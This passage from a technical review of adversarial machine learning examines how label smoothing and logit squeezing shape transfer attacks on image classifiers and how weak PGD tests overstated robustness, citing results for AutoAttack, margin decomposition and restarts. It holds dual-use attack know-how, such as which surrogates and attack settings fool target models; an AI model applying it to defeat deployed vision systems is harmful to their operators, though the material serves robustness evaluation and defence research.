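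Zhang, Benz and colleagues report that relative cross-entropy pushes the true class further down the ranking on both surrogate and target models, so equal weights are not a defect in themselves. But equal weights could slow an attack that only needs a single wrong class to overtake the true class within a tight budget.

The same paper reports that a network's logits almost always sum to nearly zero, on both clean and adversarial images. If that sum stays constant as the pixels change, the logits' gradients sum to zero, and the smoothed surrogate's input gradient reduces to −α∇z_t. The first step then lowers the true class's logit without targeting any particular wrong class.

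Fu and colleagues use a one-dimensional toy example to show how an attack can miss adversarial examples within the budget. The attacker moves in the direction that lowers the true class's logit, but another class's logit overtakes it elsewhere.

### Targeted attacks at the start and near success

If the attacker chooses "fox" as the label for a targeted attack, the steps follow

Σ p_i (∇z_fox − ∇z_i),

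where the sum runs over every class except "fox". Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, derive the same weighted sum for the features that enter the network's last layer. Here the weights belong to the classes that "fox" has to beat, including the true class.

At the start, "cat" has most of the probability and so most of the weight, even after mild smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, "cat" gets 92% of the weight and each of the other eight classes gets 1%. With 1,000 classes and the same α, "cat" gets 90%. Only heavy smoothing reduces this share substantially. With ten classes and α = 0.9, it falls to 21%.

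The two-pixel image shows how a targeted attack differs from an untargeted one. The table uses the same pulls as before and α = 0.1 for the smoothed surrogate. Near success, it assumes the ordinary surrogate's logit for "fox" is 10 above "cat" and 14.6 above "dog", while the smoothed surrogate has fully accepted "fox", with equal gaps to the other two classes. The direction column omits the total weight, which affects only the gradient's size.

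| Stage | Surrogate | Total weight | Direction | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ordinary | about 1 | (−1.50, 0.40) | (−, +) |
| Start | Smoothed | 0.97 | (−1.53, 0.39) | (−, +) |
| Near success | Ordinary | 0.000046 | (−1.51, 0.40) | (−, +) |
| Near success | Smoothed | 0.067 | (−2.00, 0.30) | (−, +) |

All four steps have the same signs, and each raises "fox" relative to "cat" by 1.9η. With other pulls, the direction could differ more near success, because the smoothed surrogate again gives equal weight there to all the classes ranked below "fox". At the start, though, mild smoothing can change the direction only slightly through the residual.

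In a targeted attack, the total weight is large at the start and shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident in the chosen label, which is the opposite of the pattern in an untargeted attack. Weng and colleagues followed 50 adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and found that, with cross-entropy, the chosen class's logit lead over the other classes rose quickly and then stopped growing. Transfer to VGG-16 was much worse than with a loss that kept the lead growing. They attribute the stall to vanishing gradients, since the chosen class's probability is close to 1 once its lead exceeds about 6.

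A smaller gradient shouldn't stop a sign-based attack by itself, and at a logit lead of around 10, where the stall appeared, the gradient is far from underflowing in 32-bit arithmetic. Momentum accumulated from unnormalized gradients could explain the stall, because the large early gradients would keep outweighing the small later ones. The relative weights of the competing classes could also contribute, since cross-entropy on a confident surrogate mostly weights the strongest competitor, and the target model may rank the competitors differently.

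Two remedies fit both explanations: softening the surrogate's outputs with a temperature, and using the logit loss, which maximizes the chosen class's logit. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out that this loss's derivative with respect to that logit is always −1, so it doesn't shrink as the attack nears success. This matters because targeted attacks are often long. That paper mentions 300 iterations, and *S⁴ST* (2024) uses 900, so much of an attack may take place after the surrogate already predicts the chosen label.

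Label smoothing limits the surrogate's confidence much as a temperature does. If the residual were all that mattered, a smoothed surrogate should do about as well as an ordinary one at the start of a targeted attack, and possibly better near the end.

### Changes in the Jacobian

The examples so far gave both surrogates the same pulls, but training with smoothed labels also changes the network that produces them. In MNIST experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, label smoothing alone reduced the difference between the true class's pixel derivatives and another class's, but it reduced the logit gap at least as much, so robustness fell very slightly. Adding random noise to the training images reduced the derivative difference much further.

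With noise, both regularizers made the logits' gradients smaller. Label smoothing also aligned the gradients more closely with each other, and both of its effects grew with α. Logit squeezing spread out the angles between them, without the same overall alignment.

Alignment between logit gradients is hard to interpret because the attack depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same vector to every logit's gradient makes the gradients more parallel but leaves those differences, and therefore the attack, unchanged. PGD also takes the same steps if smoothing shrinks the differences evenly. But if smoothing shrinks some pixels' contributions more than others, or reverses them, the differences change direction and may no longer match those of the target model.

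An attacker can undo a change in the residual without retraining the model by choosing another loss, such as the margin loss, which puts all its weight on the leading wrong class. When Fu and colleagues switched to the margin loss in their white-box test of the heavily smoothed model, robust accuracy fell only from 74.83% to 74.10%. If equal weights on the wrong classes had been the main obstacle, the switch should have lowered accuracy more. This suggests that the logit gradients themselves were poor attack directions, but the evidence is weak because the wrong classes' logits are nearly tied in such a model, which makes the choice of leading class almost arbitrary.

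Changing the attack loss cannot undo what training did to the Jacobian, because the input gradient of any loss computed from the logits is a weighted sum of the same Jacobian rows. Targeted attacks make it easier to tell whether the weights or the Jacobian caused a change in transfer. Mild smoothing barely changes the weights at the start of a targeted attack, so if it sharply lowers targeted transfer, the likely cause is the Jacobian.

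## How the regularizers misled white-box robustness tests

The adversarial examples that a white-box attack finds are real failures, but the attack may miss others, so it can't show that a model is robust. Robust accuracy under a given attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can leave that bound far too high.

From 2018 to 2020, researchers repeatedly published high robust accuracies for models trained with logit squeezing or label smoothing. When others searched harder for adversarial examples on similar models, they usually found them for most of the images that had seemed safe.

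### Cheap defences in 2018

Shafahi and colleagues recount that David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow used label smoothing in 2016 as a less computationally demanding replacement for defensive distillation, an earlier defence that trains a network on another network's softened outputs. Researchers trusted adversarial training with PGD more, but it requires a lot of computation because every batch of training images needs a new attack. Kannan and colleagues took about six days to train one ImageNet model this way on 53 machines, each with one graphics card.

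That model kept 3.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks. Adversarial logit pairing, which also trains the model to give an image and its perturbed copy similar logits, raised accuracy to 27.9%. The paper mainly compares this result with 1.5%, the accuracy of the best earlier defence in its table.

Logit squeezing was attractive because it requires almost no extra computation. On MNIST, a squeezed model trained on noisy images kept 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Training on noisy images without squeezing gave only about 25%. On ImageNet, label smoothing kept only 1.6% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for adversarial logit pairing on the same architecture.

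Kannan and colleagues used at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each in their ImageNet attacks, within a budget of 16/255. A pixel could therefore move at most 20/255 in total, but one that started at an edge of its allowed range would have to move 32/255 to reach the other edge. They did caution that they had not proved robustness and that later attacks might succeed.

### More steps against adversarial logit pairing

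A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that the defence's developers had released. They first used the developers' evaluation code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered the accuracy. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

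With the same 16/255 budget, the targeted attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%, and the model gave 98.6% of the images the label the attacker had chosen. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Around some images, the defended model's loss was lower and bumpier than an ordinary model's when plotted along two axes, the sign of the gradient and a random vector. PGD needed more steps on this surface, but at the full budget both models' accuracy fell to roughly 0%.

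Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said in private correspondence that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The released model was a residual network, while the 27.9% came from an Inception network. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the released model had also been trained on clean examples, whereas the original paper mainly recommended a mix of clean and adversarial ones. The attack therefore broke the released model and cast doubt on the published figure, but didn't test the model that produced it.

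### Step sizes and restarts against logit squeezing

Mosbach and colleagues also examined the methods that need less compute. Since nobody had released a model trained with logit squeezing, they trained their own, adding random noise to the training images as in the original method. They searched over the attack's step size and number of steps, then ran it from many random starting points and kept the most harmful result for each image.

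The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images per dataset. Adversarial training used only perturbed images. Attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted.

| Dataset | Training | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | With many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
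| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the default attack made the squeezed model look considerably more robust than the adversarially trained one, but the stronger attack reversed the ranking.

On MNIST, the stronger attack used 200 steps of 50/255 instead of the default 40 steps of 2.55/255. A single run with these settings reduced the squeezed model's accuracy to 39.0%. Reducing it to 5.0% took 10,000 restarts, or up to two million gradient calculations per image.

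Many restarts can matter because successful starting points may be rare. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, a single run misses it 99.9% of the time, but 10,000 runs will almost certainly find one. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual MNIST images for a closely related model, trained to give random pairs of clean images similar logits. For some images, the loss rose above −ln 0.1, about 2.3, only from a good starting point. Above that value, the true class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine classes must be more probable.

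In plots of the loss surface, both the paired and the squeezed models had local maxima around some images, which may explain why the tests overstated their robustness. PGD moves uphill on this surface, so with small steps it can get stuck on a minor peak near the image. Larger steps can move past that peak, and a different starting point may lead to a higher one.

Robustness tests could be misleading even when the attack avoided the model's gradients. Under SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs, the MNIST model trained with logit squeezing still had 54.1% accuracy.

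Adversarial logit pairing did better in some of these tests. On CIFAR-10, a model with pairing kept 10.7% accuracy after all restarts, while the best adversarially trained model without pairing kept 7.3%. But the accuracy of a Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that pairing may add some robustness, though much less than claimed, and that a distorted loss surface could explain part of even that gain.

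Their squeezed MNIST model was already weaker than the original under the same default attack (70.6% versus 86.4%). The two models evidently differed, but it is hard to see why this difference would protect the original from a stronger attack.

### The ratio of logit gap to gradient gap

Optimistic results continued to appear in 2019. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* argued that smoothing makes a model more robust by squeezing its logits. Summers and Dinneen reported more than 40% accuracy under 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10 for a smoothed model trained without adversarial examples.

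Shafahi and colleagues tried to explain why regularizing the logits might help. They used the ratio from the previous section, which estimates the smallest per-pixel change that makes a wrong class overtake the true one. This ratio is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap, which is the total difference between the two logits' pixel derivatives.

A model can increase this ratio by widening the logit gap, shrinking its logit gradients, or aligning those gradients so that a perturbation that lowers the true class's logit also lowers the others. On MNIST, adversarial training narrowed the logit gap but reduced the gradient gap much more. Shafahi and colleagues wondered whether directly penalizing large logits or logit gaps would also reduce the gradient gap.

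The ratio is only a first-order estimate. It closely matched measured robustness on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack, but 20-step PGD reduced the same adversarially trained model's accuracy to 45.84%, about nine percentage points below the prediction. On MNIST, where the budget is much larger, the ratio predicted 56.73% accuracy for an adversarially trained model that kept 95.25%. More importantly for masking, the ratio uses only the gradients at the original image. A model that is flat there but changes quickly a short distance away gets a high score, even though it may have adversarial examples well within the budget.

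Label smoothing alone didn't raise the ratio on MNIST, because it shrank both gaps. Adding noise during training changed this, as the next table shows. The transferred perturbations came from an ordinary model.

| MNIST training | White-box PGD, 40 steps | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.00% | 29.33% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 0.00% | 19.81% |
| Noise only | 11.24% | 89.44% |
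| Smoothing, α = 0.2, and noise | 76.81% | 89.50% |
| Squeezing, β = 2, and noise | 79.13% | 89.47% |
| Adversarial training | 93.20% | 96.81% |

Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the regularizers normally shape the network only at the training images, and that noise extends their effect to the surrounding points, which an attack has to cross. They observed that less noise worked better against one-step attacks and more noise against iterative ones.

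High accuracy under transfer attacks doesn't prove robustness either. The model trained with noise alone withstood 89.44% of the transferred perturbations but kept only 11.24% accuracy under white-box PGD. A transfer test can expose gradient masking when a model does badly on it, but a model may do well only because the surrogate was poorly matched to it.

### Did anyone attack the noise-trained models?

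On CIFAR-10, the best squeezed model had 52.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues also ran stronger attacks on a similar model. Nine restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%. In a separate test with a margin loss and a single start, accuracy fell from 49.73% with 20 steps to 40.94% with 1,000, which is below the 20-step result for adversarial training.

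They also removed the limit on the perturbation, which reduced accuracy to 0%, and found that the loss surface around eight images looked smooth. A model can pass these useful checks and still have adversarial examples that PGD misses. They varied the number of restarts and the number of steps separately, but the attack that had broken squeezed models a year earlier combined both with a larger step size.

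Nobody seems to have published a later attack on the exact models that Shafahi and colleagues trained. The closest evidence is earlier work by Mosbach and colleagues, whose squeezed MNIST model used the same strength (0.5) and noise standard deviation (0.5) as one of those models. Under the default attack, the Mosbach model kept 70.6% accuracy and the Shafahi model kept 72.44%. The Mosbach model fell to 5.0% under the full search, so the Shafahi model would probably have fallen a long way too.

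The evidence for CIFAR-10 is weaker. The squeezed model that fell to 1.7% was a smaller network, trained with somewhat less noise and a different squeezing strength, and it was attacked with a budget of 16/255 instead of 8/255. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 models may have had some real robustness, but their published figures are only upper bounds because the attacks were fairly limited.

### Heavy smoothing on CIFAR-10

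Fu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with several strengths of label smoothing (α) and no added noise, then attacked each with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The models appeared substantially robust only above α = 0.3, and most robust at 0.9. The usual setting of 0.1 therefore wouldn't have attracted much attention as a defence, whatever its effect on the model as a surrogate.

They then tried a wider range of attacks on the α = 0.9 model and on an adversarially trained one.

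| Attack | Smoothed, α = 0.9 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| One-step gradient sign | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| Multi-targeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Diversified starts, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |

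The PGD rows already give reason to doubt the smoothed model's measured robustness. The steps in each attack add up to twice the perturbation budget, so using more steps makes each one smaller. On the adversarially trained model, each increase in steps makes the attack slightly stronger. But on the smoothed model, going from 10 steps to 20 raises its accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, and even the one-step attack is stronger than 20-step PGD.

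The multi-targeted attack chooses a different wrong class at each restart and raises that class's logit relative to the true one. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. The original table labels the Auto-PGD results "AutoAttack", but Auto-PGD is only one component of AutoAttack. Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) first takes a few steps that push the logits in random directions, then continues with a margin loss. ODI fooled the smoothed model on almost every image but only slightly improved on PGD against the adversarially trained one.

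A different kind of attack also depended on where it began. Fu and colleagues ran the original Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimizes the size of the perturbation together with a margin loss and can start anywhere, including outside the budget. When they started from a completely black image, the smoothed model kept 8.49%. When they started from the image under attack, it kept 37.83%. The adversarially trained model kept 42.12% and 43.14%. (They measured the perturbation by its overall length here, so these numbers don't compare directly with those in the table.)

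The transfer test gave perhaps the clearest evidence. PGD perturbations from an ordinary model cut the smoothed model's accuracy to 8.15% but left the adversarially trained model's at 85.15%. At least for a model smoothed this heavily, this result contradicts Summers and Dinneen's description of label smoothing as a compelling black-box defence.

### What the failed margin loss rules out

When an attack fails, the cause may be a vanishing softmax residual. The margin loss doesn't use the softmax, so its residual is always 1 for the leading wrong class and −1 for the true class, however confident the model is.

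PGD with this loss still left 74.10%, so vanishing probabilities can't explain the failure. The result is also evidence, though weaker, that the equal weighting of wrong classes isn't the main cause.

An attack can still fail because of how the logits depend on the pixels. The gradient of the true class's logit, or of the leading wrong class's logit, may point away from the nearest adversarial example, or the search may end at a local maximum.

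ODI ends with the same margin loss and left only 0.15% accuracy, so the loss worked well enough once the search had a better starting point. ODI used 20 restarts, but they probably don't fully explain the result, since the multi-targeted attack used 18 random restarts, also varied the target class, and still left 25.02%.

Fu and colleagues interpret these results to mean that label smoothing changes the gradient's direction, which leads attacks to poor local solutions. They say they don't know why it has this effect.

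### The imbalanced-gradients explanation

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) give a more specific explanation in *Imbalanced Gradients*. The gradient of the margin loss has two terms, one that raises the logit of the leading wrong class and one that lowers the logit of the true class. If the terms have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel moves, and that may be the wrong way.

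In a one-dimensional example, PGD starts at x = 0 with a budget of 2. The true-class term pulls strongly towards +2, and the wrong-class term pulls weakly towards −2. PGD follows the stronger term to +2, where the model is still correct, and so misses the model's error at −2.

To measure the imbalance, they take only the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. They sum the absolute value of the combined gradient over the pixels where the true-class term is larger in magnitude, do the same where the wrong-class term is larger, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. Suppose that on three such pixels the wrong-class term is (−0.2, −0.3, 0.5) and the true-class term is (1.0, 0.9, −0.3). The combined gradient is then (0.8, 0.6, 0.2). The true-class term is larger on the first two pixels, which sum to 1.4, and the wrong-class term is larger on the third, which gives 0.2, so the imbalance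 ratio is 1.4 / 0.2 = 7.

The most direct test was to attack with one term of the margin loss at a time. On a model with standard adversarial training, either term alone worked worse than the full loss, as expected when an attack ignores half the information. On four defences with high imbalance ratios, raising the largest wrong logit and ignoring the true one worked better than the full loss.

Ma and colleagues turned this into an attack called margin decomposition. In each 100-step run, the first 20 steps use only one of the margin loss's two terms, and the other 80 use the full loss. The attack switches to the other term at each restart. They also trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without label smoothing of strength 0.5.

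| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 51.15% | 44.54% |

In both cases, smoothing improved the PGD result but not robustness under the stronger attack. It also increased the imbalance ratio, especially with ordinary training. The explanation given is that smoothed labels push the wrong classes' logits towards a common value, which shrinks their gradients and lets the true-class term dominate.

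A network's logits usually sum to nearly zero, as the previous section described. If the sum stays at zero and the nine wrong logits of a ten-class model stay equal, each wrong logit is minus one ninth of the true logit, and their gradients have the same ratio. The true-class term is then nine times as large as the wrong-class term. Both terms point the same way in this ideal case, so any conflict between them has to come from small differences between the wrong classes. An attack could easily miss those differences, although they determine which wrong class overtakes the true class first.

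### Objections to imbalanced gradients

Fu and colleagues objected that an earlier version of the paper, with Linxi Jiang as first author, claimed, without explaining how, that label smoothing causes imbalanced gradients. They also thought it went too far in attributing the whole effect to imbalance. The later version proposes a mechanism, but part of the objection still stands.

Margin decomposition separates the two terms, but it also uses steps that start at twice the budget and shrink gradually. Experiments in the same paper show that large initial steps make the attack clearly stronger. Large steps had also helped against squeezed models, for which local maxima seemed a sufficient explanation. The single-term test is better evidence for imbalance because it changed only the loss.

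Imbalance also doesn't reliably predict the size of the measurement error. Ma and colleagues note that one defence had a higher imbalance ratio than two others but was 11 and 34 percentage points more robust under their attack. They say this is because the ratio describes only the current image and can fall as the attack proceeds.

The two papers also studied rather different models. Ma and colleagues ran the standard checks for gradient masking on four defences that build on adversarial training, three of which use label smoothing. Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, attacks with unlimited perturbations always succeeded, and transfer attacks did worse than white-box attacks. Random sampling found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The defences passed all these checks even though PGD overestimated their robust accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more.

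The α = 0.9 model fails two of these checks, since a one-step attack beat 20-step PGD and transferred perturbations beat both. Very heavy smoothing without adversarial training seems to distort the loss surface more obviously than imbalance alone does. Local maxima, poorly directed logit gradients and imbalance can all occur in one model, and the published experiments don't show how much each contributed.

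### Current checks on robust accuracy

Guidance on testing defences had begun to take these failures into account by 2019, when *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* cited the work on logit squeezing by Mosbach and colleagues. But restarts and a search over step sizes are not always enough. On the smoothed defence adversarial interpolation, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%, while margin decomposition lowered it to 45.07%. Adding momentum to PGD made the attack weaker on three of the four defences.

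A common approach now is to run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four and needs no tuning for each model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy adapts its step size, so the result depends less on a setting that the evaluator happened to choose.
- Auto-PGD with a ratio of logit differences as its loss is unaffected if the defence makes all logits smaller or larger by the same factor. The current version also aims at several wrong classes in turn.
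- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack first finds a successful perturbation of any size and then shrinks it towards the budget, which lets it explore beyond the local maxima near the image.
- Square Attack uses only the model's outputs and doesn't need gradients.

Ma and colleagues compared AutoAttack with PGD on the smoothed defences. One was *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), which perturbs the training labels as well as the images and reduces to label smoothing in a special case.

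| CIFAR-10 defence | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |

The three smoothed defences score far above standard adversarial training under PGD but below it under AutoAttack. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's components with their own attacks, the results for these defences changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. AutoAttack therefore caught nearly all of the overestimate without treating imbalance specially.

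Using one component alone is riskier. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the heavily smoothed model of Fu and colleagues at 6.86% accuracy, while diversified starts left it at 0.15%. Output-only attacks that estimate a gradient can also be weak, because an estimated gradient can be as unhelpful as an exact one. SPSA fooled the adversarial interpolation model on 24.8% of images with its usual loss and on 40.3% with the two-stage margin loss.

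Plain PGD can still overstate a model's robustness, whether or not the model is smoothed. In the 2025 tests by Yu and colleagues, rescaling the logits at every step roughly halved the robust accuracy measured for one defence. This rescaling is meant for models with very large logit gaps. Heavily smoothed models are better tested with varied starting points, larger steps and perturbations transferred from an ordinary model.

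## Transfer success from label-smoothed surrogates

A fair test of how label smoothing affects transfer requires surrogates that differ only in their training labels. Zhang and colleagues trained such surrogates and found that label smoothing lowered transfer success in all their laboratory tests, often by more than half.

### Surrogates that differ only in their labels

The CIFAR-10 surrogates were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The surrogates for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, were ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned from pretrained ImageNet weights. The baseline surrogates were trained on ordinary labels, and the others on smoothed labels that gave the true class a probability between 0.9 (the mildest setting) and 0.5 (the strongest).

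Results for each setting are averages over three networks trained from different random seeds. Perturbations were computed with PGD at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, then tested on four target models per dataset. The target models had different architectures from the surrogates and were trained on ordinary labels.

The table shows one target model and budget for each dataset. The percentage in brackets is the share of the ordinary surrogate's success that the smoothed surrogate kept.

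| Test | Attack | Ordinary labels | True class at 0.9 | True class at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target, 8/255 | Untargeted | 79.9% | 47.5% (59%) | 50.7% (63%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target, 8/255 | Targeted | 39.4% | 9.9% (25%) | 13.5% (34%) |
| ImageNette, DenseNet-121 target, 16/255 | Untargeted | 81.4% | 35.5% (44%) | 23.1% (28%) |
| ImageNette, DenseNet-121 target, 16/255 | Targeted | 60.3% | 6.3% (10%) | 3.7% (6%) |

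These differences are much larger than the variation between seeds. In the first row, for example, the error bars are 3.4 percentage points for the ordinary surrogate and 2.0 for the mildly smoothed one.

The other target models and budgets show the same pattern. Across all of them, smoothed surrogates kept 58% to 79% of the ordinary surrogate's untargeted success rate on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 68% on ImageNette. The highest shares on ImageNette mean little because they come from the smallest budget, where attacks from the ordinary surrogate fooled the target models on only 8% to 18% of images.

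A larger perturbation budget can't easily make up for the loss. On CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks from the mildly smoothed surrogate at 16/255 did worse against all four target models than attacks from the ordinary surrogate at 8/255. On ImageNette, doubling the budget came closer to making up the difference. Attacks from the smoothed surrogate at 16/255 fooled VGG-16 27.6% of the time, compared with 28.7% for attacks from the ordinary surrogate at 8/255.

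The ImageNette experiment used label smoothing only during fine-tuning, so smoothed labels can evidently make a surrogate much worse even when they are introduced late in training. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could repair a smoothed surrogate by fine-tuning it on ordinary labels.

### The larger loss in targeted attacks

Zhang and colleagues published PGD results for two smoothing strengths, four target models and three budgets on each of two datasets. In all 48 comparisons, the targeted attack kept a smaller share of its success than the untargeted attack did.

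Part of this could be an artefact of measuring relative loss. Targeted attacks start from lower success rates, and a small weakening of the attack may remove a larger share of their marginal successes. In the first two rows of the table, the losses in percentage points are similar, at 32.4 for the untargeted attack and 29.5 for the targeted one.

Comparing attacks that start from similar success rates avoids this problem, and smoothing still seems to hurt targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. Against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary surrogate's targeted attack at 8/255 succeeded 68.8% of the time and its untargeted attack at 4/255 succeeded 70.7%. With mild smoothing, these rates fell to 15.6% and 43.4%. On ImageNette at 16/255, the success rate of a targeted attack on DenseNet-121 fell from 60.3% to 6.3%, while that of an untargeted attack on VGG-16 fell from 61.7% to 27.6%.

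Mild smoothing barely changes the class weights in the softmax residual at the start of a targeted attack, so this collapse suggests that smoothing changed the logit Jacobian.

Alternatively, a targeted attack may fail to reach the chosen label even on the smoothed surrogate, leaving little to transfer. Targeted white-box success rates for each surrogate would show whether this happens, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

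### Stronger smoothing is not always worse

Most of the drop in transfer success occurs at the mildest smoothing setting. Against DenseNet-121 on ImageNette at 16/255, moving from ordinary labels to a true-class label of 0.9 reduced untargeted success by 45.9 percentage points, and lowering the label further to 0.5 reduced it by another 12.4.

Similarly, mild smoothing already produces most of the narrowing in the logit gap. At least within this range, whether a surrogate's developers used smoothing therefore matters more to its suitability for an attack than how much they used.

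Strengthening the smoothing further had different effects on the two datasets. On ImageNette, PGD attacks from the most strongly smoothed surrogate transferred worse than those from the most mildly smoothed one in all 24 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, they transferred slightly better in all 16 comparisons at 8/255 and 16/255, and the two strengths were nearly tied at 4/255. The largest improvement in untargeted success was 5.4 percentage points, and the strongly smoothed surrogate still transferred far worse than the ordinary one.

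Zhang and colleagues attribute this uneven pattern to two opposing effects, lower curvature and less similar gradients. But the CIFAR-10 reversal disappears under AutoAttack, as the results below show, so it may be due more to PGD than to smoothing.

The results don't cover smoothing strengths below 0.1, so they don't show where the damage begins. They also don't cover models with 1,000 classes, where the same strength leaves a logit gap about twice as wide. If the narrow gap causes the harm, the usual smoothing might harm an ImageNet surrogate less than these figures suggest.

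A white-box robustness test would probably not reveal poor transfer at the mildest smoothing setting, because Fu and colleagues saw substantial apparent robustness only with stronger smoothing. An attacker could confirm that PGD fools a mildly smoothed surrogate and still end up with perturbations that transfer poorly.

### Failures on the surrogate itself

Zhang and colleagues count only images that fool both models, so if PGD gets stuck and fails to fool the smoothed surrogate, the image counts as a transfer failure. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from gradient masking on the surrogate rather than from a difference between the two models' vulnerable directions.

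The study reports only the correlation between white-box success and transfer success across all its surrogates. The correlations lie between −0.16 and 0.20 for every target model and budget, so white-box success explains very little of transfer success overall. But the surrogates also include adversarially trained and otherwise regularized networks, and pooling them could hide an effect specific to smoothing.

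In the white-box experiment by Ma and colleagues, PGD failed on about 11% of images for a smoothed CIFAR-10 model. If PGD failed about as often on the surrogates here, those failures could account for perhaps a third of the 29-point fall in untargeted success at the strongest setting. The estimate is loose because the networks and attack settings differ.

Surrogate accuracy is an even less likely explanation. Its correlation with transfer success ranges from −0.26 to 0.29 and is often close to zero. Zhang and colleagues note that the strong augmentations that gave the smallest generalization gaps produced the worst surrogates. An attacker who picks the most accurate surrogate may therefore get poor transfer.

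### AutoAttack narrows the gap on one dataset

Zhang and colleagues repeated the untargeted experiment with AutoAttack, which is less susceptible to gradient masking. They also tested a third smoothing strength, which gives the true class a target probability of 0.7.

| Test | Attack | Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target, 8/255 | PGD | 79.9% | 47.5% | – | 50.7% |
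| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 62.9% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target, 16/255 | PGD | 92.8% | 59.9% | – | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target, 16/255 | AutoAttack | 83.2% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 72.2% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet-121 target, 16/255 | PGD | 81.4% | 35.5% | – | 23.1% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet-121 target, 16/255 | AutoAttack | 83.3% | 32.8% | 26.6% | 22.8% |

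On CIFAR-10, mild smoothing reduced transfer success much less under AutoAttack than under PGD. At 8/255, the reduction was 8.6 percentage points under AutoAttack and 32.4 under PGD. Across the four target models and three budgets, the mildly smoothed surrogate kept 83% to 95% of the ordinary surrogate's success under AutoAttack, compared with 59% to 77% under PGD.

AutoAttack transferred better than PGD from the smoothed surrogate and worse from the ordinary one, which closed the gap between the two surrogates. The gain from the smoothed surrogate is what one would expect if PGD had been getting stuck. Transfer from the ordinary surrogate probably fell because AutoAttack is designed to find any perturbation that fools the model under attack. PGD keeps raising the loss after the surrogate has made a mistake, which can help the perturbation fool a second model.

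The remaining difference on CIFAR-10 is small enough to be uncertain. At 8/255 the error bars overlap, at 7.9 points for the ordinary surrogate and 9.4 for the mildly smoothed one. The smoothed surrogates did worse in every CIFAR-10 comparison, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparisons reuse the same few surrogates.

On ImageNette, using AutoAttack instead of PGD made almost no difference. In the test shown, the mildly smoothed surrogate kept 44% of the ordinary surrogate's success under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack. This suggests that the perturbations found by AutoAttack's better search were specific to the smoothed model. The two experiments differ in image size, surrogate architecture and pretraining, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

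An attacker with a smoothed CIFAR-10 surrogate would do better with AutoAttack than with PGD, but better still with PGD on an ordinary surrogate. Zhang and colleagues report only PGD results for targeted attacks on these surrogates, so the much larger drop in targeted success on CIFAR-10 might also shrink under a stronger attack.

### Smoothing as part of a larger recipe

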